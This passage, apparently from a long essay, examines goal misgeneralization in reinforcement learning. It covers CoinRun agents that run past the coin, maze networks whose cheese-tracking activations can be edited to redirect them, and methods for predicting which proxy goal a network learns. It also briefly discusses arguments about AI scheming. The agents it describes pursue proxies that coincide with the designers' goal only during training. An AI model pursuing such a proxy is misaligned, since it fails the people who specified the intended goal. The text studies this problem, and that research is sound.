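| Network | Target | Coin in cell 10 | Coin in cell 2 |
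|---|---|---|---|
| Coin network | c | Walks right to cell 10 | Walks left to cell 2 |
| Wall network | w | Walks right to cell 10 | Walks right to cell 10 |
| Mixed network | (c + w) / 2 | Walks right to cell 10 | Walks right to cell 6 |

If the coin is always in cell 10 during training, both numbers are always 10 and the networks behave identically. Someone able to read the weights could still tell them apart without running them in a new level.

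The wall network computes the coin's position but does not use it, so finding a representation of the coin inside a network does not show that the network pursues the coin. The mixed network represents and uses both numbers, yet with the coin in cell 2 it reaches neither the coin nor the wall. There is a definite fact about how it works, but that fact does not favour either goal.

### The actor and the critic

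Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with an actor-critic method. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the situation on the screen. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. After training, the actor can play without the critic.

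The experimenters compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of an image the estimate was most sensitive to, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This method measures the effect of tiny pixel changes, so the coin can show up even if removing the whole coin has no clear effect.

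To see whether the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an actor that matched the critic would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the actor kept moving right, into places with lower estimates.

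If one part of this system holds its goal, the actor is the better candidate, because it selects the actions. Deleting the critic after training would not change any of the agent's moves. The critic assigns values to situations, as people do when they want something, but those values are forecasts. A high value beside the wall means that reward is likely to follow, which was true in training. In a different design, a program might search for the moves that lead to the critic's highest values. The same critic would then steer the agent, and the wall would be a good candidate for the agent's goal.

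Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned to value the right thing. An engineer who checked only the critic might therefore approve an agent whose actor pursued something else.

These tests provide less evidence about the inside of the actor. The permeable wall is itself a separating case, in which the experimenters watched where the agent went. The result shows that the actor was not heading for the wall to stay there, but it does not identify which features of the screen made it move right.

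### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks with the cheese in a corner region, which ranged from a single square for the first network to 15 by 15 squares for the last. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, which has 3.5 million weights and was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

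They began with its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the paths to the cheese and to the corner parted at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Someone who always predicted "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, which removes almost two fifths of the errors. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when it was:

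- far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the decision square,
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

The last of these is surprising, because an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps, not how close the cheese looked. Mini and colleagues are less sure that this closeness has an influence than that the number of steps does. They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues.

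Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. About halfway through this network, 32,768 activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. Researchers call these grids channels too, though they are not colour channels. Each place in a grid corresponds to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that when they moved the cheese, the high values in eleven of the grids moved with it.

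To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the eleven channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

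A second measure gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the replacement came from a maze chosen without regard to the cheese, and by 0.88 percent when it came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For eleven channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger contrast, but they note that the average does not distinguish many small changes from a few large ones at important squares.

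### Redirecting the mouse

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, at one position in one of the eleven channels, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every destination, and it worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

They measured success by the probability that the agent would walk straight from its starting square to the target. Because longer paths are less probable, they took the geometric mean over the t steps of the path:

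P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ is the probability of the correct first action, and so on. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a pause or wrong turn about 1.3 percent of the time. With 0.695, it would do so about 2.6 percent of the time. It could still arrive more often than that by a less direct route. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

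They also changed all 32,768 activations at once. To make a "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. They then added or subtracted this vector at every step the mouse took. For a "top-right vector", they compared a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner with the same maze without that path.

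| Change to the activations | Effect on the agent's choices |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No more likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the first and add the second | Both effects together |

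Alex Turner, who supervised the study, says he does not know why two of these changes do nothing. He also found that a top-right vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger one. The vectors give some control over the network, but they do not simply raise or lower the strength of each goal.

### A desire for cheese or a record of where it is?

The eleven channels may record where the cheese is without being part of a desire for it. If someone tells a traveller that her bus now stops on another street, she will walk to that street, but her wish to catch the bus has not changed. Moving the cheese signal could redirect the mouse in the same way.

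Several of the results fit this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, although in a few mazes it did not. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Adding the vector had no effect, which would make sense if the network already detects the cheese, since a stronger signal might well change nothing.

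Turner accepts that these channels may mark a position. He uses "a motivation to seek cheese" to mean the part of the computation that draws the agent to a place that moves with the cheese. Any motivation in a network must consist of simpler operations that are not motivations, so we should not be surprised if one of them only marks a position.

This is a good reply, but it implies that the eleven channels are at most part of the goal. The later layers could have steered the mouse away from the marked place. The signal is part of pursuing cheese because those layers turn it into movement towards the cheese. The edits are evidence of this connection, and the same connection was needed to distinguish the coin network from the wall network in the corridor example.

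The first of the 15 networks is the closest parallel to the coin agent, because in training its cheese was always in the same corner square. Turner reports that this network never goes out of its way for cheese, and his explanation is that the cheese was never relevant to its decisions in training. The network might still represent the cheese without using it to choose actions. In these networks the actor and critic share every layer except the last, so a signal in the shared layers could be used by the critic alone.

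### Did training select one goal?

Turner argues that the fifth network did not learn any single goal that was compatible with training. Going to the top-right region did not by itself earn the full reward, because the cheese could be in any of the open squares there. Going to the cheese did, but the trained network does not reliably go to the cheese. He thinks the network instead learned several influences that become stronger or weaker depending on the situation. He therefore rejects, for this network, the common account in which coinciding goals earn equal reward and inductive bias determines which one is learned.

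One can resist this by attributing a conditional goal to the network. The mice of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, could have the goal of reaching the cheese if it is close and otherwise heading for the corner. Behaviour alone gives little reason to call this two goals instead of one goal with a condition.

The edits give some reason to prefer Turner's description. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened one tendency and left the other in place, and the two vectors together produced both effects. A description with two parts explains this better than one that treats the condition as indivisible. But Turner's argument does not apply to the first network, whose goals coincided perfectly. He accepts that it simply learned to go to the corner square.

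### Predicting new behaviour from familiar inputs

If a network's internals settle how it will behave in a case that separates the goals, researchers should be able to predict that behaviour by examining the network on ordinary training data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* bases its predictions on how an agent trained rather than on the network's internals, but other recent work has tried to predict behaviour from the internals.

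Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- Counting rule: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting rule: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when read from left to right.

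The string "(())" passes both rules, while "())(" passes the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Each of the million training strings passed both or failed both. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings that passed only one of the rules, some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group followed neither.

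The researchers examined the networks' attention heads, components that determine how much each position in the input contributes to a result. Some heads reliably distinguished positions where the closing brackets had outnumbered the opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on training-type strings usually followed the nesting rule on the separating strings. Checking for these heads improved the predictions even when the researchers already knew the training settings, such as the number of layers.

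This is good evidence that networks that behave the same in training can already differ inside in ways linked to what they will do later. But these networks classify strings and take no actions, so the evidence is about rules and only indirectly about goals. The researchers also had to test the networks on separating strings to find out how well the sign worked.

When Li and colleagues disabled the heads that predicted the nesting rule, they found that some types had been suppressing it. They also studied 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. An internal pattern predicted how a network would treat new sentences, but disabling the heads with that pattern did not change its behaviour on those sentences. Li and colleagues compare such signs to genetic correlations, like the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. A sign of this kind can help predict what a network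 will do without being part of the cause.

The small third group is a more serious problem for the second answer. These networks judged separating strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have judged training strings this way, because they would have given the wrong answer for half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that a circuit from early in training survived, and that the networks suppressed it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, one process may produce an agent's behaviour in training and another its behaviour in a separating case, and someone who says the goal is "what is inside" has to say which process counts.

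Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with parts that do affect the output. They studied when language models still answer correctly after the type of question changes, such as from prices in dollars to prices in lira. They first located the internal variables that produced correct answers to ordinary questions. Then they copied the value of such a variable from the model's processing of a new question into its processing of an ordinary one. If the model now gave the same answer it had given to the new question, they took this as a sign that it had used the same method on both questions and that the answer to the new one was correct.

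Across five tasks, this approach ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than earlier methods did, with an average improvement of 13.84 percent on a standard measure. But it requires running the model on the new question and reading its activations. It can therefore show that the model is still using a familiar method in a new case, but it can't predict beforehand whether the model will.

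Researchers can sometimes tell from an agent's activations what it is about to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could predict which squares it would step on and in which directions it would push boxes. This helps to distinguish an agent that plans from one that only reacts. It would not by itself show which of two coinciding goals an agent had, because in training the route to the coin is also the route to the right-hand end.

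### What an edit can show

When Mini and colleagues set an activation to +5.5 where there was no cheese, they put the network into a state that the maze on the screen would not have produced. The equivalent in the corridor is to set c to 2 while the coin is in cell 10. The coin network then walks left and the wall network still walks right, as if someone had moved the coin. One could object that the edit is only another separating case, built inside the network instead of in the level, and does not reveal any goal the agent had before.

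The edit is an artificial separating case, but it changes only the numbers passing through the network and leaves the connections between them as they were. In the coin network, c produced every step to the right during training, and the edit reveals that dependence. An electrician who disconnects a wire to see which lamp goes out learns which lamp the wire was supplying before. In the same way, we can learn from an edit what the network's behavior depended on before the edit, provided that the rest of the network works as it normally does.

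That condition may not hold. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the effect of disabling a head on training strings and the effect of disabling it on separating strings, so a part's role in familiar cases is a poor guide to its role in new ones. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different values in one maze. They were surprised that the network behaved coherently when they added whole vectors, since it had not been trained to handle such changes. An edit may also activate a process that had no influence during training.

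Swapping in real activations reduces the risk. Suppose the corridors in training have different lengths, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. An experimenter could replace the coin signal in a long corridor with the one from a short corridor. The coin network would stop early, while the wall network would walk on to the end. Both signals would have occurred in ordinary training levels, but never together. The same result across many pairs of levels would be strong evidence of which signal had guided the agent in training, and the experiment wouldn't need a level where the coin was away from the wall.

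A negative result would be harder to interpret, because some networks may have two processes that each suffice to produce the right action. Disabling either would then leave the behaviour unchanged, even though both had been at work. Mini and colleagues found such redundancy in their network, where cheese still influenced the agent in ways that the eleven channels did not explain.

### The dispute over goal realism

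Even a complete account of which signals guide a network might not be an account of its goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against what they call goal realism, the view that an agent's goal is a fact more basic than its behaviour and explains that behaviour. They mainly criticise the argument that future AI systems will probably scheme against people because many more goals would lead a system to scheme than would not. They think this argument assumes that a system has a "goal slot" whose contents are separate from the machinery that achieves the goal.

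They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an agent learns many responses that different situations activate, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. One of their reasons is that a network with a separate goal slot would have to keep information and abilities that its actual task does not need, so that it could pursue any goal put into the slot, whereas training usually favours specialization.

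They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation, scores each by the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest score. If it searched enough plans, it would find ones that exploit errors in the scoring, rather than become cunning at avoiding lawsuits. One such plan would tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

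A third argument concerns a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor noted that natural selection could not distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots, since the dots in their environment were usually flies. He took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope reply that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has a perfectly definite inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

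These arguments work well against a goal slot, but the maze network is a mixed case. Its responses depend on the situation, much as Belrose and Pope would predict. But moving one signal could change where the mouse went while it still found its way through the maze, so its destination was partly separable from its skill at getting there. Training a network as a whole does not rule out such separation, since evolution selects whole organisms and they still have distinct organs.

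The hospital example supports the conclusion about the CoinRun critic. The critic's estimates favoured the wall, but the agent did not stay there. Someone who locates goals in mechanisms can accept this by saying that a goal depends on how the parts work together, including the part that generates plans. On that view, the example shows only that we should not infer a system's goal from one component with a suggestive name.

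Someone who rejects goal realism can also reduce goals to mechanisms rather than behaviour, and say that a network's goal consists in which features it represents and how they control its actions. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a footnote that a reductionist may want to reduce goals directly to brain states. They reply that an agent's goal cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, and that philosophers usually take this kind of dependence as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals.

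The same reasoning implies that the weights are more basic than the behaviour, because a network's responses to possible inputs cannot change unless its weights change. Belrose and Pope could reply that goals also depend on an agent's surroundings, since a change in circumstances might change what an agent aims at even if its brain stayed the same. That would show that mechanism alone is not enough to determine an agent's goals, but it would be an equal problem for the view that only behaviour matters.

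Defenders of the behavioural view have a better argument from how training works. Reinforcement learning directly makes some actions more probable and others less so, regardless of which internal process produces them. This is a good reason not to expect training to create one neat internal goal, but a weaker reason to ignore whatever process it does create, because that process determines what the network does in levels where training never adjusted any action.

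### What each view says about the coin agent

For someone who reduces goals to mechanisms, the coin agent was pursuing the coin during training if the actor's movements depended on a signal for the coin, but not if they depended on something else that also led it to the right. The test levels suggest that they depended on something else, but the experimenters did not trace the actor's computation, and it could resemble the mixed network, with a weak influence from the coin.

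The behavioural view gives different results depending on which behaviour counts. In their footnote about dependence, Belrose and Pope count what an agent would do in any possible situation. By that standard, the coin agent already differed from a coin-seeker during training, because the two would act differently in a level with the coin elsewhere. When they discuss the frog, they count a system's behaviour in the situations it is likely to encounter, and say that good behaviour there makes it aim at the right things in "every sense that matters in practice". By this standard, the agent that runs right would be as good a coin-seeker as any other if every level it was likely to meet had the coin at the right-hand end.

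The two forms of reductionism disagree most clearly about networks that respond identically to every possible screen but work differently inside, since only the mechanistic view allows these to have different goals. The two views can agree about the coin and the right-hand end of the level. If one actor steered entirely by the coin's position and another entirely by the end of the level, they would have different goals on the mechanistic view, and also on the behavioural view if it counts behaviour on every possible level.

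## The answer from how the network learned

Reward alone cannot explain why CoinRun agents learned to run right, since steering by the coin would have earned them just as much. Something else about how they learned must be part of the explanation. People who base the answer on learning also claim that the agent was pursuing the right-hand end all along, because training shaped its policy to follow that feature of the levels.

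The rest of the explanation is inductive bias, which leads a learner to one generalization when the data fit several. In a network it can come from the network's design, the training algorithm or anything the network learned earlier. Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive bias. They say it also requires training varied enough to make the agent competent in new situations, and a proxy that coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it later. They think almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the conditions don't explain why an agent learns the proxy. They expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent guidance. For example, an agent that runs right can make progress on every step, but it reaches the coin only once.

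A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows why the strength of such a bias matters. Suppose an intended goal and a proxy have the same optimal policies throughout training, but in some other situation every optimal policy for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal. If a training method could produce any agent that is capable in training, it could produce one that pursues the proxy outside training. A strong enough bias towards the intended goal would prevent the method from producing some of those agents, so the theorem would not apply. With a weaker bias, the theorem would still apply, and only the probability of getting an agent that pursues the proxy would change.

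Inductive bias determines which goal a network learns only when the training data fit more than one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels was enough to outweigh that bias.

### One recipe, many networks

People who ask which goal an agent has may be asking about one particular network or about what a training recipe produces. A recipe includes the game, the reward, the algorithm, the network's design and the length of training, but not the random seed.

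A training recipe may not determine which goal a network learns. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek differed only in their random seeds, yet some preferred lines and others preferred gems. Each network's weights still determine how it will respond to a line and a gem, so the question has one answer for each network, though for some that answer will be "a mixture" or "neither".

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found such variation in image classifiers. They trained 15 networks of the same design from different initial weights, and all 15 became almost equally accurate. They showed each network sets of three pictures: an object, another object of the same shape in a different colour, and another of the same colour in a different shape. The network had to give the first object the label of one of the other two. On photographs from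 a psychology laboratory, the networks chose the object of the same shape 62.8 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. On a second set of photographs, with plain white backgrounds, the average was 95.8 percent. A network's accuracy barely predicted how strongly it preferred shape.

Each network's preference also fluctuated during training, by up to three standard deviations. A question about one network therefore has to specify a point in training. Stopping a little earlier might have produced an equally accurate network with a noticeably different preference.

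However, all 15 networks favoured shape, and the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues ran to the right under several different seeds. In such cases, someone who knows the recipe can predict a new network's behaviour with some confidence. When results vary by seed, they can only estimate probabilities. Knowing the seed too would remove the uncertainty in principle, because the recipe and seed together determine the course of training, but usually the only known way to find out the result would be to run the training.

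### How children get past the rabbit

Developmental psychologists have long used inductive bias to answer the gavagai puzzle. As Ritter and colleagues tell the story, John Macnamara introduced Quine's example to the field in 1972, and psychologists drew a lesson that Quine had not intended. Children do learn what words mean, so they must somehow ignore most of the possible meanings. Psychologists proposed several biases that would help:

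- Whole objects: a child assumes that a new word refers to an entire object, not to one of its parts.
- Categories: a child assumes that the word covers the everyday category the object belongs to.
- Mutual exclusivity: a child assumes that a word names only one category of object.
- Shape: a child extends the word to things of a similar shape more readily than to things of a similar colour, texture or size.

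Experimenters test these proposals by giving a child an unfamiliar object with a made-up name and asking which other objects have the same name. If the bias towards whole objects is real, a child who hears "rabbit" never seriously considers undetached rabbit parts.

The biases that guide a network's learning can themselves come from earlier learning. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that simple networks can develop a preference for shape from fairly few categories and examples. Across 20 networks with different seeds, growth in this preference correlated with growth in vocabulary (0.76). An earlier study of toddlers similarly found that a growing preference for shape predicted when a child's word learning would speed up.

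This does not answer Quine. In a footnote, Ritter and colleagues adopt a pragmatic definition of meaning, on which someone understands a word if they apply it to new objects in the correct category. A child who took "rabbit" to mean undetached rabbit parts would pass that test, since the parts are present whenever a rabbit is. The psychologists explain how children come to use words as the people around them do, but Quine never doubted that children learn to do this. He could also redescribe the bias as a preference for undetached parts of whole objects.

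The coin and the right-hand end do not raise this difficulty, because a bias towards places and a bias towards objects lead to different behaviour in some levels. But the comparison with children raises another. A child's guess about a word is usually correct because the speakers who taught it had similar biases when they were children. Richard Blythe, Andrew Smith and Kenny Smith point out in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* that languages adapt to their learners, so a word whose meaning learners could not infer would come to mean something else. A designer's intentions do not adapt to a network's biases in this way. If the designer wants the coin and the network's bias favours the end of the level, the agent's guess will differ from what the designer intended, and there is no community that shares it.

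### How weak the bias can be

Blythe and colleagues also worked out how much help a learner needs. Many psychologists had assumed that nobody could learn a word with infinitely many possible meanings unless some bias ruled most of them out from the start. In the model, a learner hears the same word repeatedly, and each time several possible meanings come to mind, always including the true one. The learner keeps only the meanings that have come to mind every time so far, and has learned the word when one is left.

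Number the wrong meanings from the most plausible to the least, and let a_m be the probability that meaning m comes to mind on any one occasion. If the occasions are independent, meaning m survives t of them with probability a_m^t. If the meanings are also independent of one another, the probability that the learner has eliminated all of them is

L(t) = (1 − a₁^t) × (1 − a₂^t) × (1 − a₃^t) × …

Each factor approaches 1 as t grows, but because there are infinitely many factors, their product may not approach 1. Learning succeeds in finite time only if the sum of the survival probabilities shrinks to zero.

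This condition allows a very weak ranking, such as a_m = 0.99/m^0.01. The most plausible wrong meaning then comes to mind 99 percent of the time, the thousandth 92 percent and the millionth 86 percent. On a typical occasion the learner has infinitely many candidates in mind, yet about 99 in 100 learners would identify the word within 460 occasions. The most plausible wrong meaning causes almost all of the delay, because a slow learner who has eliminated it has usually eliminated the others too.

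Some rankings that look stronger can fail. If a_m starts at 90 percent and falls in proportion to 1/ln(m + 1), the thousandth meaning comes to mind only 9 percent of the time. But the probabilities far down the list fall too slowly, so with infinitely many meanings the learner never finishes. This hardly matters in practice, because the learner fails only with about 10^18 candidates or more. A learner who counts how often each meaning comes to mind can succeed even if the true one comes up less than half the time, as long as it comes up more often than any other.

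A learner in the model cannot eliminate a meaning that comes to mind on every occasion, as Quine's undetached rabbit parts might. To solve this, Blythe and colleagues suggest that learners find some of these inseparable meanings more plausible than others. Plausibility in the model is the chance that a meaning comes to mind, so a learner who once fails to think of undetached rabbit parts discards that meaning for good. The learner's bias alone eliminates it, since nothing in the scene counted against it.

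An agent trained with every coin at the right-hand end is in a similar position. Training on more levels of the same kind can settle which goal it has only by giving the bias more time to take effect.

### Coloured shapes in small mazes

Jason Brown and Edward Young trained reinforcement learning agents on goals with two features, colour and shape, to find out which biases the agents have. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, each agent moves through mazes of 8 by 8 squares towards an object that is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 on every other step. If the object is always a red cross and the maze contains nothing else to collect, "go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" coincide in every training level.

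The experimenters trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy further on one of the red or black objects. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, and 108 in all. They later added 190 agents to test a method of prediction, bringing the total to 298. The training levels for these added agents could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

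For the tests, the experimenters added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They had each agent play 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together. An agent could have preferred a blue ring to a red plus, the red plus to a green cross, and the green cross to the blue ring. Brown and Young checked for consistency with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each object gets one score per agent, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

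P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

An agent's scores, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the direction of 89.73 percent of the held-out preferences, excluding near ties. Most of the agents' choices therefore fit a single ranking of objects.

Shape usually influenced these rankings more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence of all the features and black the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds, so predicting its goal from a general rule that shape beats colour would have given the wrong answer.

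The result for black may not be due to bias alone. The maze walls are also black, and an agent that walks into a wall wastes a step. "Go to black things" therefore does badly in training, and does not coincide with "go to the cross" even when the cross is black. Going to red or blue things doesn't have this disadvantage.

Agents retained what they had learned in the first stage after completing the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour came to value crosses, but kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. The effect was more striking when the two stages shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone, and its preference for red became stronger. Both agents finished with the same training, in which red and the cross always appeared together,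 but their different histories led them to rely on different features.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that training selects the goal that takes the fewest parameters to specify. If a goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, more combinations of the remaining weights will serve it, so training is more likely to reach one of them. The post compares this to hitting a surface rather than a line in three-dimensional space. It includes no experiments, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The results from the agents trained on two red objects support the commenter's view, because the relative simplicity of "red" and "cross" was the same for an agent with either history. But simplicity could still explain what an agent learns in its first stage.

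### Simulating a training history

Brown and Young went on to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, without examining the agent. Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It has five steps:

1. Describe each object by a list φ, which marks its colour and its shape among the ten possible features. Describe the simulated agent by ten latent variables, w. A table of numbers S, the saliency matrix, converts these into the value the agent gives an object, v = φ · Sw. The table specifies how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.
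2. Convert values into choices. Reaching neither object has a value of 0, so the probability that the agent reaches object a when b is also present is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1).
3. Write down what training encourages. If p is the probability of reaching the training goal, the objective is J = p + τh(p). Here h(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when p is one half. The number τ controls how far the simulated agent falls short of perfect pursuit.
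4. Simulate training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that increases J fastest. If there is a second stage, start it from the values of w at the end of the first.
5. Use the final w to predict the agent's choices for all 276 pairs. Compare the predictions with the choices of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the common starting value of w to reduce the error.

The fitting in the last step uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together. In levels without a distractor, each simulated training step changes w by

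(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ,

where v is the value of the goal object. The change stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a fully trained agent gives its goal a value of 1.43 and reaches it about 81 percent of the time.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces the effect of training history. Suppose all values start at zero and training on one feature never affects another. Each stage then raises the goal object's value to 1.43 and divides the increase between its colour and shape in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for the cross and 3.5 for the diamond.

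| Training | Value of red | Value of the cross shape | Value of the diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent gives a red cross a value of 0.81 for its colour. The second stage can add only 0.63, and a third of that goes to red. An agent trained only on the red cross would favour a blue cross over a red ring, while the agent trained in two stages would favour the red ring.

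With the full method, Brown and Young predicted the direction of 87.71 percent of preferences, again leaving out near ties. When they excluded mazes in which an agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03 percent. Both tests somewhat favor the method, because it was fitted to the same data. But the predictions were almost as good for agents left out of the fitting, with an average error of 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely. When they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, the error for agents with two stages was 0.185, about half the error from assuming equal likelihood.

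A version of the method that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse than the complete method, with an error of 0.204 on the full data against 0.151. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. An agent's earlier training therefore matters a good deal, but the order of the stages explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The order matters mainly when the stages share a feature.

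The method bases its predictions on training history, so it would predict the same result for two networks with the same history and different seeds. Brown and Young trained only one network for each history. They argue that the many similar histories in their data partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages, such as the overall strength of the cross, but it doesn't show how much a second red-diamond agent would resemble the first, or whether the remaining errors come from differences between seeds or from faults in the method.

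### Shape in these mazes, colour in earlier ones

The earlier maze agents of Langosco and colleagues usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so they seemed to have the opposite bias. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The shapes were much easier to see in the later study, where Brown and Young drew every square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels. In the largest of the earlier mazes, the line often disappeared from view, which limited what an agent could learn from its shape.

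The two groups also used different colours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the apparent preference for colour to yellow being a mixture of red and green, and Brown and Young used no mixed colours. They also averaged over many pairs of objects, so that no single pair could decide the result. The networks had different designs too, although both groups used the same training algorithm.

Neither group changed these things one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them mattered most. The agent trained on a red diamond followed red, even though it had the same design and the same kind of maze as the agent that followed crosses, which suggests that the particular shape is part of the explanation. A thin diagonal line may be a weak cue for such a network, as the diamond seems to be. A rule that networks prefer shape, or that they prefer colour, is too general to predict what a new agent will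 pursue.

### Does the bias make it the agent's goal?

Suppose a training recipe has produced a hundred agents, and all of them ran past the coin to the end of the level. The same recipe has just produced a new, untested agent. Its designers have excellent reason to expect it to run right. It is less clear whether the recipe's bias also makes it true, before any test, that the right-hand end is this agent's goal.

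The best argument that there is a fact about which goal a network has starts from what happens during training. For the agent trained on two red objects, red and the cross earned the same reward in the second stage of training. But if the simulation represents the network fairly well, training mostly used the existing response to red and built only a weak response to the cross. Someone watching the weights change could in principle have seen this. It would be a fact about the agent's past that did not depend on any case that separates the two goals, and it would explain why the agent moved towards the red cross in the levels it had played.

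If an agent's goal depends on its history, the agent can also have a goal and fail to pursue it. A heart that stops beating is still an organ for pumping blood, because that is what hearts evolved to do. Similarly, if training shaped an agent to reach white lines, we can say it malfunctions when it wanders in a maze with two of them. It is harder to distinguish a malfunction from a different goal if the goal is defined by what the agent would do.

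The comparison with the heart can also support the opposite conclusion about the coin agent. The designers attached the reward to the coin, and the agent's weights changed as they did because it kept touching coins. One could therefore say that training shaped the agent to get coins, and that it malfunctions when it runs past one. To conclude that its goal is the right-hand end, a defender of the historical answer has to say that the goal depends on the feature the policy came to rely on, not the feature that earned the reward. But that reliance is a fact about the finished network, so the history becomes a way of finding out about it.

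Those who think a bias is only useful for predicting behaviour can build on this. Two networks could have the same weights even though one learned from rewards for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end, and the other from rewards for reaching the end itself. They would respond identically to every screen and work the same way inside. If an agent's history helps determine its goal, the two may have different goals. But someone who already had the weights could not predict either network's behaviour any better by learning which was which.

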